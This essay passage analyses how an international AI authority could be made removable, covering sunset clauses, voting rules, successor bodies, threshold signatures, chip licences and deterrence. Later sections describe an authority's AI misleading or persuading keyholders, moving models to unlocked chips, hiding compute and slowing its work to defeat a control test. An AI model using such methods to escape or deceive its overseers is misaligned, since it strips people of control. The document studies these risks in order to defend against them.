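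In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that moratoriums on technology tend either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans, and that an indefinite pause on AI would be considerably worse than a brief one. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within a few years, while many countries' bans on human cloning have no end date.

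Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broad agreement that its methods work. These conditions are sensible, but somebody has to decide when they have been met. If that decision requires the Council's consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place alone.

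### Expiry dates and the votes that renew them

Under a sunset clause, an authority closes on a fixed date unless its members renew it. A deadlock over renewal therefore ends the authority, which helps both the people it mistreats and the states it is about to punish. Company charters show that expiry dates can give outsiders power, but the Syrian case shows that a cheater's ally can also use them.

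An expiry date also weakens deterrence before the authority closes. If punishment takes six months, a state that starts cheating five months before then will get away with it. If members are 60% likely to renew, the chance of removal is 40%, which is too high in the first example above. Members could avoid this by voting on renewal two years before the expiry date. If they voted to close the authority, it would keep its full powers for those two years, long enough to punish anyone who tried to take advantage.

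The size of the majority matters as much as the date. Suppose an authority has thirty members, and sixteen want to keep it. It closes if renewal requires two thirds of the votes, but stays open if dissolution does. Alternatively, a two-thirds vote could renew it for a full term, and a smaller majority for only one year. Divided members would then have to vote again soon, and neither side would win outright from a deadlock.

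Intelsat had another way to deal with deadlock. Some important decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 percentage points from other members. If the members did not agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches within sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. Forethought notes that Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead without any European votes, so it gained most from waiting.

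If a state cannot vote while the authority is investigating it, the authority could open investigations into its critics shortly before a renewal vote. Such suspensions still seem reasonable, but an independent court would have to approve each one, and the charter could limit how many members lose their votes at once.

Members may also vote to renew the authority indefinitely, which would end later renewal votes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the countries without nuclear weapons lost a regular chance to bargain with those that had them. An AI authority's charter could prevent this by allowing only fixed-term extensions.

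### Replacing officials and dividing the work

Members could dismiss the authority's leaders while leaving its rules in force. A state under investigation would then gain less from a dismissal, because the new director would inherit the evidence and the duty to act on it. If the vote to dismiss deadlocks, the sitting director stays in office.

But a powerful state can also use the power of dismissal against an inspector it dislikes. In April 2002, the United States persuaded members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The US government accused him of mismanagement. He believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have complicated the American case for war. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful.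 The treaty and its inspections continued, so the damage was smaller than if the members had closed the organisation.

Germany's constitution prevents parties that agree on nothing else from combining to bring down a government, as they could in the last years of the Weimar Republic. Since 1949, parliament has been able to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one in the same vote. This has succeeded once, in 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. If an AI authority had this rule, dismissing its director would never leave the post empty, but a bad director could stay in office if opponents couldn't agree on a replacement.

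Another option is to give inspection and enforcement to separate bodies. Members could then close an abusive enforcer without losing the inspectors who warn them of cheating. Nuclear agreements already divide some of this work. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits on American and Russian missiles came from separate agreements.

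If the enforcer's members deadlock, the cheater escapes official punishment, but everyone can still see the evidence and individual states can respond. However, the enforcer may act even when the inspectors' reports don't support it. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

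### A successor agreed in advance

A successor can keep a cheater from escaping punishment when members remove the authority. If the successor carries out the old authority's punishments with probability *s*, the cheater's expected loss becomes *p*(1 − *r*(1 − *s*))*L*. With the original numbers and a 50% chance of removal, the expected loss without a successor is 7.5, so cheating is worthwhile. If the successor is 80% likely to carry out the punishment, the expected loss rises to 13.5. Cheating wouldn't be worthwhile even if the cheater were certain that members would remove the authority, because the expected loss would still be 12.

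In the Syrian case, members created a successor only after the old team had closed. In June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia could not block the decision because no country had a veto in that vote. But for the seven months before that, no international body had the job. A gap that long could be enough for a country with the right chips to train a dangerous AI system.

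When members of an AI authority write its charter, they could also write a successor's charter, choose the successor's first leaders and set aside its budget. If they later deadlocked over improvements, the successor would start under the charter already written. The old authority's officials would therefore gain nothing by prolonging the talks, whereas the United States benefited during Intelsat's delay. The successor might still hire the same staff and repeat the same abuses, since much of the East India Company's administration carried on under the Crown. Members could reduce this risk by barring the old leaders from senior posts and giving the successor access to the old authority's records.

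The handover also has to work if the old authority refuses to leave. Its AI systems would need to stop obeying the old board on the day the successor took over, and the member states would need a way to enforce that change.

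## Shared keys and threshold authorization

Cryptography gives member states one way to enforce a handover. The authority's machines could be built to obey an order only if it carried a valid digital signature, and several governments could each hold part of the key that makes the signature. This is threshold authorization, a technically enforced rule that an action needs the consent of at least *t* of *n* keyholders. No official could then command the machines alone, and the governments could refuse to sign orders from a board that wouldn't leave.

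### How to split a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number among several people so that any *t* of them can recover it together, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any three of five governments should be able to recover it. Someone picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and writes down the parabola *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². Its value at *x* = 0 is the secret. Each government receives the value at one other point as its share: *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 21, *f*(3) = 34, *f*(4) = 51 and *f*(5) = 72.

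Governments 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret, which is the parabola's value at *x* = 0, by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. But if only governments 1 and 2 cooperate, their shares also fit 5 + 6*x* + *x*² and 9 + 3*x*², so the secret could just as well be 5 or 9. If they knew that every number was whole, they could still work out that the secret was odd. Real systems remove this clue by replacing each number with its remainder after division by a large prime.

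When Shamir's method is used alone, whoever picks the parabola knows the key, and the computer on which three governments later combine their shares also holds it. Anyone who copied the key while the shares were being combined could give orders alone from then on.

With a threshold signature, nobody puts the full key together. Each government uses its share to make a partial signature on one order, and enough partial signatures combine into a valid one. In a toy version, the signature is the key multiplied by a number that stands for the order, say 10. Governments 1, 2 and 3 multiply their shares by 10 to get 120, 210 and 340. The same formula as before gives 3 × 120 − 3 × 210 + 340 = 70, which is the key, 7, multiplied by 10. Multiplication is easy to undo, so real schemes use an operation that is practically impossible to reverse.

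Governments can also generate the shares jointly, so nobody knows the full key even at the start. They can replace the shares from time to time without changing the key, which makes any previously stolen shares useless.

A simpler option is for each machine to require separate signatures from, say, seven of nine governments. Unlike many threshold signatures, these leave a record of who approved the order, so members who wanted to hold one another responsible might prefer them.

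### Internet keys and missile keys

The internet's domain name system turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, has used a signing key to protect the system's top level, the root zone, against forgery. Secure devices at two sites, in Virginia and California, hold the key. Each site has seven keyholders from around the world, and at least three must take part before a device will work. If both sites lost the key, five of another seven people could help restore it from a backup.

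The keyholders meet about four times a year for a filmed ceremony with a published script, and each ceremony normally produces enough signatures for about three months. In April 2020, when the pandemic kept most keyholders from travelling, some sent ICANN's staff the keys to their deposit boxes and watched by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, which was sensible but meant that the system could run for most of a year without anyone's further consent. An AI authority could ask its keyholders to do the same in an emergency.

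In an American Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew elsewhere has to do the same. These rules protect against a rogue officer, but not against a reckless president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Similarly, nine keyholders who all took orders from the authority's director would not protect the member states from the director.

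### Choosing a threshold for nine keyholders

Suppose nine governments each hold one key, and each has an independent 20% chance of being hostile, meaning it would use its key to harm the others. Hostile governments can order something harmful if they hold enough keys to reach the threshold, or block something necessary if the other governments hold too few to reach it.

| Keys needed | Chance that a hostile group can order the action | Chance that a hostile group can block it |
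|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.00005% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

The best threshold depends on whether it would be worse to act wrongly or to wrongly fail to act. An attack on a data centre could start a war, so it might require seven keys, which gives a hostile group only about a 0.03% chance of being able to order one. Suspending the authority's operations might require only three, so that a hostile group could hardly ever block a suspension to protect an abusive board. But a hostile group would then have about a 26% chance of being able to suspend an authority that was doing its job, and easy suspension weakens deterrence.

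Members could reduce this problem by letting three keyholders suspend the authority for thirty days and requiring five to extend it. A hostile group would have only a 2% chance of being able to extend the suspension. The charter would also have to limit repeated suspensions, or the same three keyholders could start a new one every month.

These figures depend on the governments being independent. In March 2022, hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network that required five of nine keys for a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the keys. The holder of a fifth had once let the company sign on its behalf and never withdrew the permission. The hackers got all the keys they needed by breaking into Sky Mavis's systems.

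Allies who always vote together should therefore count as one keyholder with several keys. Suppose the nine governments consist of a bloc of four, a bloc of three and two independent countries, and each bloc or country has a 20% chance of being hostile. The two blocs have seven keys between them, so a hostile group can order an attack if both blocs are hostile. The chance of this is 4%, more than a hundred times higher than before. The chance that a hostile group can trigger a suspension rises from 26% to 36%, because either bloc can do so alone. If seven of the nine belonged to one alliance, the chance of a hostile attack order would be 20%, the same as with a single keyholder.

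### Keys that start, stop or renew

A start key authorises a new action, such as training a more capable AI system. A stop key authorises a command to halt machines. A renewal key extends an expiring licence, so the machines stop unless enough keyholders sign again.

| Kind of key | If the keyholders do nothing | How the authority might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No new action begins | Carry on with what it already has permission to do |
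| Stop | The machines keep working | Block the signal |
| Renewal | The machines stop when the licence expires | Collect licences in advance, tamper with the clock or replace the machines |

A start key can keep an authority from becoming more powerful, but it can't end one that already has all the AI it needs. A stop key could end such an authority, but only if the command to stop reaches the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block any such command. The paper concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that somebody can refuse to renew.

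People outside an authority can remove it if they hold a renewal key and the authority can't operate without the licensed machines. A stop key can also make removal possible if the authority can't block it, for example if a host country can cut off the electricity.

Stop keys and renewal keys can let the same number of governments end the authority. If a stop order needs three of nine keys, any three governments can end it. They can also do so if renewal needs seven of nine, by refusing to sign. But a deadlock ends the authority only if the governments hold renewal keys, which work like a sunset clause in this respect.

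A machine with a three-month licence can keep working for up to three months after its keyholders turn against it. A one-week licence would let them end the authority sooner, but a missed renewal meeting could then shut it down by accident.

### Chips that need permission from several governments

Petrie and colleagues propose building such licences into AI chips. Their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts the chip and a second processor inside a sealed enclosure. The second processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip and can block forbidden computations. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Governments could set the rules jointly and require several signatures for a large training run, or for any use at all.

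A licence that expires on a certain date needs a clock that the chip's owner can't slow down, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock among the second processor's requirements. Another design gives each chip a fixed allowance of computation that only a new licence can top up.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how governments might share control. Every major power or bloc in a small group of approvers would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, but a majority of approvers could extend it. Without majority extension, one approver could threaten to shut down the world's chips unless the others met its demands. It might carry out the threat if it had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running.

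Letting approvers extend old rules creates another opportunity to cheat. If an extension needs only a few signatures, a few approvers could agree with the rest on a stricter version, then secretly extend the looser one and keep using it in their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, having chips report which version they are running, or keeping each approver's key in a device that blocks signatures on conflicting versions.

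Aarne and Petrie's arrangement makes it easier to keep chips running than to change the rules that govern them. With five approvers, one can block any change to the rules, but it takes three to let the current rules expire. A single approver that benefits from a bad rule could therefore keep it in place for years. They also consider letting a large majority change the rules, but expect major powers to insist on a veto, because without one the other approvers could together cripple a type of chip used mainly by one country.

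Many chips would perform essential work, so everyone could be in danger if their licences lapsed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with expired licences might fall back on a permanent set of basic permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. These permissions would always allow small computations and the running of some AI models that governments had already approved as safe. An authority could no longer shut down a country's hospitals to punish it for sheltering a critic. Governments would also find it easier to end the authority if their own hospitals could keep running. However, the permissions would be hard to design, because nobody could reliably force users to install a correction if the first version contained a loophole.

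FlexHEGs could also entrench an authority. If its board held the renewal keys for everyone else's chips, every country would need its permission to use advanced AI. Even with shared keys, a member that wanted to leave couldn't change the rules on the chips it already had, so it would have to start making chips without the locks. Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage, because it stops powerful states from suddenly abandoning an agreement. Members could remove the authority only if its own chips had locks and the members held the keys.

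### What engineers could build in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of governing AI through hardware, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Shared cryptographic control of training runs is rated speculative. As of April 2026 it had no prototype, and nobody had settled who should choose the keyholders or what should happen if one didn't respond. FlexHEGs, off-switches inside chips and licences that chips enforce themselves still needed research and development.

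Some of the parts already exist. Companies sell AI chips that can prove which software they are running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. In one design, 10,000 separate locks of about 40,000 transistors each would occupy less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100. An enclosure that can withstand a government with months of physical access is much harder to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure.

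Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop the hardware, and about four more years to get it into enough data centres. If they had started in April 2026, shared control would have become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. An authority founded before then would probably begin with unlocked chips. Ansari also warns that governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make most of the advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the work would take.

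*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include chips with expiring licences, while four include kill-switches and four require an authority's approval before a training run.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy gives states a collective off-switch for an international body. It builds the threat of sabotage described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) into the body's design. The body, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, develop safe AI there, and let states use it for approved purposes. Its early government would follow the model of the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss.

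The body could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best AI models and, in the most serious cases, to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Member states could switch off computing sites remotely if enough of them agreed. The strategy suggests a threshold of about 30% of members as an example, but allows for one above half. Members could also pause AI development against the body's wishes. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities to limit casualties.

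This comes closer to making the authority removable than any of the three plans with draft termination rules, because it gives outsiders two separate ways to act without the authority's consent. A low threshold also lets a large minority stop an abusive body even if the majority wants to protect it.

The number of members matters less than the number of independent blocs. If each of a hundred members independently has a 20% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least thirty are hostile is about 1%. If the members vote in ten blocs of ten, and each bloc independently has a 20% chance of being hostile, that chance rises to about 32%.

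The remote off-switch is also a stop key, and the body would run the sites that must receive its signal. Members would be safer if the computers also needed regular renewal from them. States might hesitate to switch the computers off because they would depend on them for their best AI. The strategy would reduce this problem by eventually returning more computing power to national control, but states would be most dependent in the early years, when the body's executive would also be strongest.

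### When keyholders can't use their keys freely

A keyholder may sign because someone has threatened her family, or because her government has told her to. Splitting the keys among several countries makes threats harder to carry out, since the authority would have to threaten several people protected by different police forces. Splitting them doesn't help if the governments all profit from an oppressive authority and want to keep it. They can keep renewing its licence, and their citizens have no separate way to stop them through the shared keys.

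Keyholders may also misunderstand what they are signing. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Several people had to approve transfers from the wallet, but the hackers had altered the signing software so that it showed them a routine transfer while they were signing away control of the wallet. The signatures were genuine and enough people had signed, but they had all seen the same false information.

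An authority's AI could mislead its keyholders in a similar way, or persuade them. It might write the reports they read and answer their questions better than any critic could. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one false report convinces all nine governments to approve a harmful order. The chance that at least seven governments would approve the order then rises from 0.03% to about 1%, and adding more keyholders who read the same report wouldn't lower it.

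Rost argues that the power to shut down an AI must not require abilities that its holders lack. Keyholders could therefore base renewal on facts they can check themselves. For example, they could agree to sign only if their inspectors had entered every site that month and electricity meter readings matched the authority's accounts. They wouldn't have to understand the AI or win an argument with it. If the authority had kept the inspectors out, the keyholders would not sign, however good its explanation was.

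### When the authority no longer needs the locked chips

A key can also become useless without anyone stealing it. The authority could replace its locked chips with unlocked ones, or its AI could become efficient enough to run on computers that never had locks. The AI would then keep running even if governments refused to renew the licence.

Aarne and Petrie propose inspecting chip factories and thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 chips with sabotaged locks, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 such chips, the chance would be about 10%. The authority shouldn't choose the samples or keep the only register of chips, since it could then easily leave its own unlocked chips off the list.

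Small hidden sites would be hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also report that the research group Epoch AI had located sites containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had looked only for large sites. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the main danger would be chips hidden before the agreement began. But as advanced AI came to need less computing power, fewer hidden chips would be enough for it.

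FlexHEGs could make it harder to move the AI itself. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that it can run only on other approved devices. This protection could fail if the authority successfully tampered with even one device that held the model, because it could then copy the model onto unlocked chips.

Member states could test whether they still had control by letting one site's licence lapse each year and checking whether its work continued elsewhere. If it did, and no other licensed site had spare capacity, the authority would probably have computers that the members didn't know about. An authority that expected the test might deliberately slow its work, so the members would have to choose the site and date without telling it.
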